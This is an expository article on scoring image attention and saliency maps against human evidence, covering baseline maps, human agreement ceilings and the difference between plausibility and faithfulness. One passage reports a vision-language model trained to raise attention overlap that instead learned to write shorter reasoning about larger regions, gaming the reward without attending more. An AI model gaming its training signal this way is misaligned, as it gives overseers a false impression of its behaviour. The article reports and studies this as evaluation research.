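# Baselines and sanity checks for scoring attention and saliency explanations against human evidence

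## What is compared, and what a high score can show

Image models answer questions about pictures, classify them and find objects in them without giving reasons. To find out what an output was based on, researchers draw a heat map over the picture, with the brightest colours where the input mattered most. Many then ask volunteers or paid workers which parts of the picture hold the answer, and measure how well the heat map matches their choices.

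The *human evidence* for an answer, meaning the regions that people mark, uncover or look at as grounds for it, depends on the question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave online workers blurred photographs with a question about each, and had them sharpen the parts they needed to answer it. In one photograph of a player with a racket, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

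A heat map that stays the same when the question changes cannot suit both questions, but it can still score well on average over many pictures. *Localisation* is how well a map's high values coincide with the human evidence. In the same experiment, a general model of what catches the eye, which never received the questions, scored higher on localisation than the attention of the question-answering models. A localisation score therefore needs a baseline for comparison, and readers need to know what sort of map produced the score.

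### Attention maps, saliency explanations and image salience

An *attention map* shows the weights that a model assigns to image regions (or words) while computing its output. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) describes how these weights arise in most current vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and generate text. The model divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that keeps its place in the grid. Whenever the model generates a new piece of text, each of its attention heads (small units that work in parallel in every layer) computes a weight for every earlier token, which sets how much that token contributes to the head's result. To make a map, one averages the weights on the visual tokens over the words of interest and lays them back on the grid.

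An attention map depends on which heads it is taken from. Berger and colleagues worked with a 36-layer model and took their maps from two heads in layer 22, because overlap with the relevant regions was most strongly associated with correct answers there. Another reason for caution is that the model processes the image patches jointly before it generates any text, so the token at one place in the grid may carry information from another. Ordinary training also does nothing to make the weights explanatory. In the models that Das and colleagues tested, attention was an intermediate quantity that training adjusted only to lower the error on answers, and they call it fortuitous that some of the maps make sense to people.

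A *saliency explanation* is a heat map meant to show which inputs mattered to a given output of a trained model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into families in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel counts as important if a tiny change in it would move the score. Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM use the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. They weight each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part. Deletion methods, also called perturbation methods, cover or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes.

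Attention and saliency maps show only where the information a model uses is located. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, points out that such maps do not show what the model does with that information. A map that highlights a lighthouse is equally consistent with a model that responds to its outline and one that responds to its paint.

*Image salience* is different from a saliency explanation, but the shared word causes a lot of confusion. Itti (2007), in *Visual Salience*, defines image salience as the quality that makes some items "stand out from their neighbors and immediately grab our attention". It concerns pictures and viewers, and there is no model to explain. Researchers do build models to predict it, however. Judd, Ehinger and colleagues, in *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look*, recorded the gaze of 15 people who looked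 freely at 1,003 photographs for three seconds each, and trained a classifier to predict from the image where such viewers look. They call its output a saliency map, which is also the usual name for a saliency explanation.

| Map | What goes into it | Should it change with the question? | Should it change with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | image, question, trained model | yes | yes |
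| Saliency explanation | image, question (if there is one), trained model, the output to explain | yes | yes |
| Map of image salience | image | no | no |
| Human evidence | image, question, sometimes the answer, people | yes | no |

### Three claims behind one score

A paper that reports a high localisation score may be making any of three claims, and they need different tests.

The weakest claim a high score can support is that the map coincides with the human evidence. A localisation score is enough to support this claim, which can be true even when a great deal has gone wrong. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes a map that lies acceptably over a beagle while the model predicts "grass". The size of the marked region also affects the score. If people mark half the picture, a uniform map puts half its weight inside the marked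 region.

Overlap can rise even if the model attends no more to the scored regions. Berger and colleagues rewarded a model for attending to the regions that its own written reasoning mentions. An object detector, rather than people, supplied the regions. Training raised the overlap, but when they gave the model the same text before and after training, the two attention heads used for the reward put no more attention on those regions than before. The model had mostly learned to write shorter reasoning about larger regions.

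A stronger claim is that the map matches the human evidence better than a map made without the question and the model. To test this, researchers make *baseline maps* without using the model under test and score them in the same way as the explanation. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews and tried to explain its verdicts. They included three baseline maps in every comparison: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges of the image. They treated these baselines as the standard an explanation has to beat.

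Berger and colleagues compared the attention of four vision-language models with boxes that people had drawn around the relevant regions, for 1,800 image-question pairs. The outermost ring of patches received between 1.18 and 1.50 times the attention that its area would predict, but the human boxes covered that ring only about half as often as an even spread would. A centre blob therefore has an advantage over raw attention regardless of the question, which is why the bar is needed.

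Besides checking whether a map beats the baseline maps, we can change the question and keep the picture, or change the trained model and keep both the picture and the question. If the map depends on the question as the human evidence does, its high values should move from the floor to the racket when the question changes from one about the floor to one about the racket.

The strongest claim is that the model used the evidence to produce its answer, and overlap with human evidence, however high, cannot establish this. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares attention on the annotated region with attention on background windows of the same size, layer by layer. The curves for correct and incorrect answers overlap, so attention to the right region is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. This does not prove that the attention had no effect, since the model may have used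 the right region and still answered incorrectly.

Supporting a claim that a model uses a highlighted region requires an intervention, such as deleting the region and recording what happens to the output. Even this gives only partial support. Kuturin and colleagues used such a test to compare their maps with the baseline maps, and they regard success as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

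### Plausibility, faithfulness and shortcuts

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction also applies to images. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a heat map, this means how well it agrees with what people would regard as good grounds. *Faithfulness*, as used here, is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

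Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. They also reject labels that people prepare in advance, because these bring in ideas about what the model *ought* to rely on. Human evidence is such a label, so localisation measures plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, lists localisation metrics under plausibility, with the description "The model focuses on what a human would focus on".

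Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and rejects plausibility as a goal, arguing that people who receive an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. That seems a good argument against tuning maps until people like them, but it is a weaker one against measuring agreement with people, because disagreement can be informative when the map is faithful.

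A faithful map should score badly against human evidence when the model relies on a shortcut, something that merely happens to go with the right answer in the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recall a well-known classifier of horses and cars whose training pictures carried a photographer's watermark more often in one class than in the other. People looking for evidence of a horse would mark the horse, but if the classifier relied on the watermark, a faithful map would be brightest on the watermark.

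*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) considers how a map's score depends on whether the map is faithful and whether the model relies on the evidence people would use. If the model does use that evidence, a faithful map scores high and an unfaithful one scores low. If it uses something else, the faithful map scores low and the unfaithful one may get any score. An edge detector can score high even though its output contains no information about the model.

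Wang and Wang also built an extreme case from a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The explanation of such a model is just each weight multiplied by its pixel, so few would dispute that it is faithful. They changed the weights for the top left corner so that it had the largest value in every digit's map but raised all ten digits' scores equally. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside the box around the digit dropped from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the mismatch comes from the model, not the explanation. The same reasoning applies to real shortcuts, although this example is a little artificial. A corner that adds the same amount to every score never affects which digit the model picks, and a map of the differences between digits would leave it out.

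Medical images provide a less contrived but less clear case. Akter and colleagues trained a classifier on brain scans showing three kinds of tumour, which radiologists had outlined. It classified pituitary tumours correctly about 95% of the time, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier work on this dataset had shown that tumour type can be predicted from other cues, including the choice of brain slice. Perhaps the classifier relied on the tumour's surroundings and the map was right, or perhaps the map was wrong. The localisation score cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Akter and colleagues do not choose between them.

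They also tried a training method that encourages the maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. Across all three kinds of tumour, the share of scans with the peak inside the outline rose from 27% to 36%. Three tests that remove or restore parts of the image showed no consistent improvement in faithfulness.

We can therefore blame the model for a low score only if we have some assurance that the map reflects what the model does, and Clark and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always does. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The classifiers trained under the first condition learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score for telling the classes apart (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92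 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

Yet five saliency methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance under all three conditions, and an edge filter that doesn't use a model gave similar results. Whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common in both classes explained 2% to 3%.

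Some of that importance may be faithful. The classifiers trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. The results of another experiment are harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues repeated the study with bright pixels encoded as low numbers instead of high ones, which doesn't change the picture, and the classifiers performed about as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without a watermark, under every training condition. A low score for such a map could therefore result from the pixel encoding, even if the model uses no shortcut.

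## Collecting human evidence and measuring how far people agree

A localisation score can also be low because the human evidence is poor, or because it shows something other than what people based their answers on. The map also depends on how researchers collect the evidence. For example, people who sharpen parts of a blurred photograph mark different places from people who outline objects in a clear one. People using the same method also disagree, which limits the score any explanation can reach.

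### Uncovering a blurred picture

Das and colleagues named the dataset from their blurred-photograph experiment VQA-HAT (HAT stands for "human attention"). About 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, produced maps for nearly 60,000 image-question pairs. Workers dragged the mouse over parts of the photograph to sharpen them, and going over a spot again made it sharper still.

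They first tried three versions of the task. To compare the versions, they showed the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people, who had to answer the questions. If the first group had sharpened too little, the second group would get the answers wrong.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
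| Blurred picture, question, correct answer and original picture | 71.2% |
| (No first group: the second group saw the original) | 80.0% |

Workers who did not know the answer often sharpened large areas lightly while they searched. They also stopped too soon, mostly on questions that ask for a count or whether something is there, because they could not tell when they had found everything. Asked how many players were visible in a picture of three, a worker might uncover two, answer "2" and leave the third blurred. Das and colleagues explain the better result of the second version by the fact that a worker who knows the answer is three keeps looking until the third player turns up.

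The third version gave workers the most information but performed worst. Workers had to look at a sharp picture and imagine what someone who had never seen it would need, a task Das and colleagues describe as counterintuitive.

Das and colleagues chose the second version. Its accuracy of 78.7% is close to the 80.0% for the original pictures. They also asked workers in the second version to sharpen as few regions as possible, so its gain of 3.5 points over the first may not be due only to showing workers the answer. They report no accuracy for pictures left entirely blurred. People can guess quite a few answers from the question and a blurry outline, so we don't know how much the sharpened regions contributed to the 78.7%.

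Showing annotators the correct answer also means that their maps record evidence for that answer. If a model answers "2", there is no particular reason to expect an explanation of its output to match a map made by someone looking for three players. It therefore makes sense to score correct and incorrect outputs separately.

### Outlines, gaze and boxes

A worker who uncovers parts of a blurred picture has to search it before finding anything, even with the answer on the screen. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, object that uncovering therefore picks up irrelevant regions. They have a similar complaint about gaze. Someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings before finding the right one, but wouldn't cite those buildings as grounds for the answer.

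Park and colleagues showed workers the whole, sharp picture with the question and its answer, and had them outline the objects or regions that most prominently justify the answer. Three people outlined each picture. The dataset, VQA-X, leaves out many easy questions, such as what colour a banana is, because they also wanted written justifications and people find it hard to justify a colour. For a companion dataset, ACT-X, workers saw a photograph with the name of an activity, such as road biking, instead of a question and answer, and outlined what showed that the person was doing it.

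In the examples Park and colleagues print, the outlines are tighter than the VQA-HAT maps and include less irrelevant content. They could not test this systematically because the two datasets have few pictures in common.

Their point about gaze has better support in *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which tracked the eyes of 20 people who read a question, looked at a picture for three seconds and then answered. During the first second, people's gaze matched the objects they needed relatively poorly. The match improved in the next second. In the last second, people who went on to answer correctly shifted their gaze to the objects needed for the final steps of the reasoning, while the gaze of those who answered incorrectly drifted off target.

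Chen and colleagues made separate gaze maps for correct and incorrect answers. They rescaled each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged it inside the box around a relevant object. For the step in which a person reads off a property of an object, the average was 4.17 for correct answers and 2.03 for incorrect ones, although both groups made about ten fixations (pauses of the eye) per picture. A gaze map that pools everyone therefore includes people who looked in the wrong place.

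Chen and colleagues nevertheless prefer gaze to uncovering, because they want to know where people look while they work out an answer, and a map painted with a mouse may not show that. Park and colleagues want to know what people would point to afterwards. That seems the closer match for judging an explanation of one particular answer, whereas gaze suits a study of how attention develops over time.

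Gaze recordings also need cleaning. *ChartGaze* (2025) describes a dataset of gaze recordings from people answering questions about charts. The tracker was calibrated to an average error of 0.42 degrees, or about 17 pixels. The researchers removed blinks and head movements, and dropped the 3% of charts that people viewed for the least time.

Human attention maps vary with the method used to collect them. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked the gaze of 49 people answering questions about pictures, some of which are also in VQA-HAT. The rank correlation between their participants' maps was 0.769. These maps had a correlation of 0.710 with the gaze maps of Chen and colleagues, but only 0.612 with the VQA-HAT maps, which were collected by having people uncover parts of the picture. Sood and colleagues think that uncovering overestimates the relevant area.

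Boxes are the easiest evidence to collect in bulk, but people may not have drawn them with the question in mind. In *Visual CoT*, Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) used 12 existing datasets to assemble 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around the key region. For photographs, they mostly reused existing object boxes. For documents and infographics, they ran text-recognition software and boxed the words that matched the answer. GPT-4 wrote some of the questions.

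Berger and colleagues used this dataset to compare model attention with human boxes, and they describe the boxes as regions that human annotators considered important for each question. Going by Shao and colleagues' account, that is true of at most part of the dataset. The boxes' tendency to avoid the border therefore largely reflects where objects and answer text lie.

The boxes do contain useful information. Shao and colleagues gave their model each picture with a close-up of one region, and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.752 when the close-up showed the annotated box and 0.453 when it showed a random one. On bird photographs, though, the random box scored higher, at 0.683 against 0.577.

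Expert outlines have a similar limitation. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses radiologists' outlines of lung nodules and, for pet photographs, substitutes the silhouette of the whole animal for human evidence. Both mark the object that the label names, but a person might need only the head to tell two breeds of dog apart.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

A region of an image is *sufficient* evidence if a person who sees only that region can answer the question. If the cat is sufficient for "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger region that contains the cat, up to the whole picture. Das and colleagues would call a map necessary and sufficient if it showed the smallest region that allows a correct answer. They add that nobody can properly define such a region in pixels, because people will still recognise the cat if some of its pixels are blacked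 out at random, so none of those pixels was necessary.

The test with a second group of people checks only whether the marked regions are sufficient to answer the question. Sood and colleagues also ran such a test, hiding everything outside the gaze maps of 300 pictures. Two new participants answered 62.43% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.87% for the people who had seen the full pictures. This suggests that the maps missed little of the necessary evidence, but a map covering the entire picture would also have passed. In VQA-HAT, workers were discouraged from marking too much mainly by the instruction to sharpen little. Payment per task also helped by giving them a reason to finish quickly.

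For example, suppose a picture is divided into 100 squares, five of which hold the evidence. An explanation puts 60% of its weight evenly on those five and spreads the rest evenly over the other 95. We score it by the share of its weight that falls inside the marked region.

- If the annotator marks exactly the five squares, the explanation scores 0.60 and a uniform map 0.05.
- If the annotator marks those five and 15 more, the explanation scores 0.66 and the uniform map 0.20. The score has gone up, but the explanation now beats the uniform map by a factor of three instead of twelve.
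- If the annotator marks only two of the five, the explanation drops to 0.24, although nothing about it has changed.

Marking too little can do more harm when a picture contains two separate clues and the annotator marks only one, because an explanation that highlights the other clue then scores close to zero. The Visual-CoT boxes have a similar built-in problem. For the question "What is the material of the desk left to the woman?", the box surrounds only the desk, although one must also find the woman to know which desk is meant.

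The marked regions differ in size between datasets. The Visual-CoT boxes cover 13.2% of the picture on average, while Chen and colleagues kept only questions whose objects cover 4% or less.

### Computing a human ceiling

The *human ceiling* is the score people's maps get when compared with each other. The simplest way to compute it is to take every pair of people who marked the same picture, correlate their two maps cell by cell, and average over pairs and then over pictures. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each question in their validation set and found a mean rank correlation of 0.623.

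That figure depends on details of the scoring. The researchers shrank the maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells, and broke ties by adding tiny random numbers. Untouched cells all tie for last place. If two workers sharpened the same fifth of a picture in exactly the same way, their maps would be identical, but random tie-breaking alone would reduce the correlation from 1 to about 0.49.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, report a much lower ceiling, 0.272, for the gaze of people describing what someone in a picture was paying attention to. Eye tracking itself can't be the reason, because Sood and colleagues got 0.769 with it. One likely cause is that each viewer chose which person to describe, so two viewers could do the task properly while looking at different people. A ceiling is specific to its task and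 scoring method, so borrowing one from another study is unsafe.

With more people per picture, one can use split halves instead. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) sets out the procedure for 25 people who rated how authentic images looked. For heat maps, the cells of the map take the place of the images:

1. Divide the people at random into two groups and average the maps within each group.
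2. Correlate the two averages. Repeat with about 20 random divisions and average the results, using Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the scale near -1 and 1 so that correlations average more sensibly.
3. Call the result h. Each group has only half the people, so its average is noisier than the average of everyone. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this: the reliability of the full average is R = 2h / (1 + h).
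4. Take the square root of R. This is the highest correlation that a model can be expected to reach with the full average.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a split-half correlation of 0.356 for ratings of how safe streets look, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of 0.725. (The paper prints 0.737, slightly more than the square root of 0.525.) According to the paper, the ceiling limits agreement with the population the raters came from, not with people in general.

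Researchers often leave out the last two steps. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) reports the raw correlation between halves as the ceiling. Similarly, for five additional measures, Christian and colleagues score models against the average of all viewers but set the ceiling at how well one half of the viewers predicts the other. Ceilings computed this way are too low, so models look closer to human agreement than they are.

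### Why agreement between pairs is not the maximum

The pairwise ceiling has the same problem. A perfect explanation should score higher against one person's map than a second person's map would, because both people's maps contain noise and the explanation does not.

To see by how much, assume that each person's map is a shared signal plus noise that is independent of the signal and of other people's noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for repeated brain recordings. Let S be the variance of the signal across the cells of the map and N the variance of the noise, the same for everyone.

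Two people's maps have only the signal in common, so their covariance is S. Each map has variance S + N. Their correlation is therefore

r = S / (S + N).

A perfect map of the signal has variance S, and its covariance with one person's map is also S. Its correlation with that person is

S / √(S × (S + N)) = √(S / (S + N)) = √r.

When two people agree at r = 0.272, a perfect map could reach about 0.52. The best of the four models that Christian and colleagues trained scored 0.241 on this task. They report that as 89% of the human upper bound, which is right if the bound is the agreement between two people, but it is about 46% of what a perfect map could reach. The same calculation raises the VQA-HAT ceiling from 0.623 to about 0.79.

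The 27 viewers' own maps support the same conclusion. If every pair of maps correlates at 0.272, the average of 26 maps correlates with the remaining map at about 0.50, nearly twice the supposed maximum.

Averaging the human maps before scoring raises both the ceiling and the model's score. By the general Spearman-Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses for ratings, the average of n people has reliability nr / (1 + (n - 1)r), and the ceiling is again the square root. Under the same assumption, the figures for this model would be:

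| Human map used for scoring | Score of a perfect map | Score of the model | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 0.52 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Average of 3 viewers | 0.73 | 0.34 | 46% |
| Average of 27 viewers | 0.95 | 0.44 | 46% |

So a paper could report 0.24 or 0.44 for the same model on the same pictures. The share stays the same as long as the ceiling matches the human map used for scoring.

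Comparing each person's map with an average that includes that map overstates agreement. With only three maps, each would correlate at about 0.58 with the average even if all three were pure noise.

The derivation is only as reliable as its assumption. If everyone tends to look at the middle of the picture whatever the question, that habit counts as shared signal, and a map can get part of the attainable score by reproducing it. Some viewers also disagreed because they chose different people to describe, which is not really noise. The limit of 0.52 is still reasonable for a method that draws one map per picture, but a model given each viewer's choice of person could exceed it.

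The ceiling of 0.52 is also approximate for two reasons. First, the algebra is for ordinary correlations, but these are rank correlations. That difference would change 0.52 by about 0.01 if the values followed a bell curve. Second, 0.272 is an average over pictures, and when agreement varies a lot between pictures, the average of the square roots is lower than the square root of the average. With enough people, it is better to compute the ceiling separately for each picture.

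## Choosing baseline maps, and what each assumes about where evidence lies

The human ceiling sets the top of the scale for a localisation score, and a baseline map sets the bottom. Baseline maps differ in the information they use. Some represent pure chance, while others reflect where people found evidence in other pictures or what the scored picture itself looks like. Beating a baseline means more when the baseline uses more information.

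### Random and uniform maps

A random point map contains the least information about where evidence lies. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an early paper on the VQA-X and ACT-X outlines, describes one with all its weight on a randomly chosen cell of a 20-by-20 grid. The paper compares maps by earth mover's distance, which is how far the weight of one map would have to travel on average to turn it into the other, so lower is better. Random points scored 9.21 and 9.36 on the two datasets, while a uniform map scored 5.56 and 4.81.

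A random point is usually far from the evidence, so almost any map that spreads out its weight will beat it on this measure. If the distances are in cells, a random point would average about 10.4 cells from evidence spread evenly over the grid and about 7.7 from evidence at the exact centre. The reported distances lie between these values, as they would if the outlines tended towards the middle.

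If the score is instead the share of a map's weight inside the marked region, a random point, a map of random values and a uniform map all have the same expected score, which is the fraction of the picture that people marked. For the Visual-CoT boxes this is 0.132 on average. The three maps differ only in how much their scores vary by chance. A random point scores either 1 or 0 on each picture, so its average over 100 pictures will typically be off by about 0.03. Random values on a 14-by-14 grid are typically off by only about 0.01 on a single picture. Averaging many random draws or calculating the expected score is safest. A uniform map needs no draws, but some measures of overlap don't work on it.

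The smoothness of a noise baseline also affects the comparison. If the score comes from a box around the largest bright area, pixel-by-pixel noise produces a tiny box around a speck, and a smooth heat map will easily outscore it whatever the map shows. Blurring the noise until it is about as smooth as the explanation makes the comparison fairer.

Random and uniform maps are adequate baselines only if evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture. That is false for photographs paired with questions written by people, because photographers usually keep their subject away from the edges and people tend to ask about that subject.

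Suppose each picture is divided into 100 squares, people mark ten of them as evidence, and 72% of the marked squares across the dataset fall in the middle 36. A map that spreads its weight evenly over those 36 squares will put an average of 20% of it on the evidence, compared with 10% for a uniform map. The centered map scores twice as high, even though it is the same for every picture and question.

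Beating a random or uniform map shows only that an explanation puts its weight where evidence usually is. The 2017 version of *Attentive Explanations* infers from its model's lead over the baselines that the map "aligns well with human annotated explanations". If the baselines are random points and uniform maps, that conclusion is too strong, because a blob in the middle of the image might have beaten them too.

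### Centre maps and maps from other pictures

A centre map is a blob of weight that peaks in the middle of the image. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses a round, bell-shaped one. Its width doesn't affect the paper's scores, because they depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Width does affect scores such as the share of a map's weight inside the marked region, so for those one should choose it using images outside the test set.

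Using a centre map as the baseline assumes that evidence becomes less likely towards the edges. This nearly has to hold for large objects, because any box more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the picture must contain the centre point, where the map peaks. Consistent with this, Kuturin and colleagues found that the centre map's advantage grew with the size of the target region. An explanation that beats a centre map does more than favour the middle, but it may still follow some other regularity in the dataset.

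The average-annotation map captures where people tend to mark evidence across pictures. It is the average of the human maps for all the other pictures, after each has been placed on a common grid and scaled to the same total weight. For example, if people mostly marked the lower half of the picture because the questions were about things on tables, the average map will show that pattern, unlike a centre map.

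As with the human ceiling, the average must leave out the picture being scored, because even unrelated maps correlate with an average that includes them. The correlation is about 0.45 for five pictures and 0.10 for a hundred. If a dataset has several questions per photograph, the average should leave out every map of the photograph being scored, or it will contain information about that photograph's contents.

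Yin, Paunesku and colleagues (2026), in *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models*, show why it is worth running more than one of these baselines. They asked GPT-5 to find where a small X-ray map of a tissue sample belongs in a larger microscope image. No explanation is involved, but the baselines are the same: a randomly placed box, a box in the centre, and a box at the average true position for the dataset. The score is the intersection over union, meaning the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. These are the results when the method already had the right box size:

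| Method | Collection of 5 image pairs | Collection of 9 image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random box (expected score) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Centre box | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Box at the average true position | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

GPT-5 compares well with the random box on both collections, but the box at the average true position scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on both. The centre box was useless on the smaller collection but scored highest of the four on the larger. With so few pairs, these scores are very uncertain (the 95% interval for the centre box's 0.25 runs from 0.06 to 0.48), so GPT-5 may really be better or worse than these baselines. Yin and colleagues also describe averaging over the whole dataset, which would include the case being scored. With five cases, that case would contribute a fifth of the average.

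Another baseline is a single human map from a different picture, which will usually score lower than the average of many such maps. By the same algebra as for the human ceiling, if maps of different pictures correlate at 0.16 with each other, the average of a large number of them will correlate at about 0.40 with a new one. But averaging blurs the maps together, while a single map keeps the size, sharpness and separate patches of real human evidence, so it is a good check on whether maps score higher just for looking like human ones. It also helps in interpreting the ceiling. If two people's maps correlate at 0.60 on the same picture and at 0.16 on different pictures, much of their agreement depends on the picture, but not all of it.

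A more refined baseline averages only the maps for similar questions. Evidence for questions about floors is mostly near the bottom of the picture, wherever other objects are. The average map for floor questions therefore depends on the type of question but uses no information about the picture being scored. An explanation that highlights lower regions for floor questions should score higher than this map before anyone concludes that it found the floor.

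### Edge maps, image salience and object masks

The remaining baselines use the scored picture, but not the question or the model under test. An edge map shows how abruptly brightness changes at each point. A common way to make one is the Sobel filter, which compares the pixels on either side of a point, horizontally and vertically, and combines the differences. One then adds up the edge strength in each grid cell.

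An edge map will score well if evidence tends to lie in detailed areas. That assumption is reasonable for questions about writing or faces, but not for questions about the colour of the sky. Foliage and patterned carpets also produce strong edges. An explanation that beats an edge map is less likely to be mostly tracing outlines. This is a real concern because an edge filter gave results similar to those of five saliency methods in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

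Models of image salience use more than edges, and they differ in what they count as eye-catching. Christian and colleagues scored three of them:

- **Itti-Koch** marks places that differ from their immediate surroundings in brightness, colour or orientation, at several scales.
- **GBVS** (graph-based visual saliency) marks places that differ from the rest of the image, so it captures contrast over longer distances.
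- **Spectral residual** marks the parts of an image that depart from the usual mix of coarse and fine detail in natural images.

None of the three needs recordings of where people look, but the classifier by Judd and colleagues does. Its inputs include contrast, colour, distance from the centre of the picture, and detectors for faces, people and cars, so its map is partly a centre map and partly a mask of people. Modern deep models usually start from a network trained to recognise objects, which is then trained further to predict gaze. They are the hardest salience baselines to beat because they capture much of what viewers find interesting as well as what stands out visually.

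An explanation that beats Itti-Koch does more than mark local contrast, but it may still be marking faces, which a deep model would also have marked. Christian and colleagues blurred each salience map by the amount that suited it best before scoring it. This is good practice, since a sharp map can score lower than a smooth one just because it is slightly out of place.

A mask of people, faces or objects gives every pixel on them the same weight and all other pixels none. The mask can come from outlines supplied with the dataset or from a detector. It suits datasets in which most questions concern people, where an explanation that beats it must do more than locate them. It is a poor baseline for pictures with a single object if the human evidence is an outline of that object, because the mask is then practically identical to the evidence and no explanation could beat it. Pictures with several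 objects are more informative, because the mask covers all of them and a good explanation should pick out the right one.

### Prominent and background evidence

Image salience is a strong baseline when questions concern prominent objects, because the photographer, the question writer and the viewer are all drawn to much the same things. For "Which game is being played?", a salience model and people looking for evidence will probably both mark the player and the racket. For "What type is the surface?", the model will probably mark them again, while people mark the floor.

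In that second case a salience map can do worse than chance, because it puts most of its weight away from the floor, while a uniform map puts some weight there. Beating salience then proves very little. Averaging over both kinds of question hides this, so it is better to score them separately and use the strongest baseline for each. The task also matters for gaze. The best captioning model that Christian and colleagues trained clearly beat all three salience models when people described what someone was paying attention to, but did not beat GBVS when they described the scene in general.

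The same effect has been measured in heart recordings. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise four heart conditions from electrical traces and tested 13 saliency methods on them. Medical guidelines specify which part of each heartbeat shows the condition. One baseline was the trace itself, with each moment weighted by the size of the signal, much as an edge map gives weight to strong edges. The table shows the percentage of each map's weight that fell in the relevant part of the heartbeat.

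| Map | Right bundle branch block (evidence in the tall spikes) | Atrioventricular block (evidence in a nearly flat stretch) |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| The trace itself | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 96.2 | 28.1 |

Integrated gradients is a saliency method that averages the gradient over inputs ranging from a blank one to the real one. On the first condition it easily beats both baselines, the trace and random values. On the second it still beats the trace by a wide margin but does worse than random values. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one of the four conditions. Gumpfer and colleagues measured agreement with the guidelines, not faithfulness, so a low score could mean that the classifier used something else. However, another method put 71.4% of its weight in the relevant part for the same atrioventricular classifier, so the choice of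 method evidently matters a lot.

### How a centre map changed the view of object localisation

Choe and colleagues applied a centre map, and a more demanding baseline, to research on weakly supervised object localisation. In this task, researchers train a classifier on labels such as "duck", without object locations, and then use its heat map to draw a box around the object. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), from 2016. A classifier can often recognise a duck from its head alone, so CAM maps tend to cover only part of the animal. Later methods tried to spread the map over the rest, mostly by hiding parts of the picture or of the model's internal features during training.

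These methods seemed to work. Between 2016 and 2019, the published percentage of pictures given both the right label and a good enough box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large collection covering 1,000 classes.

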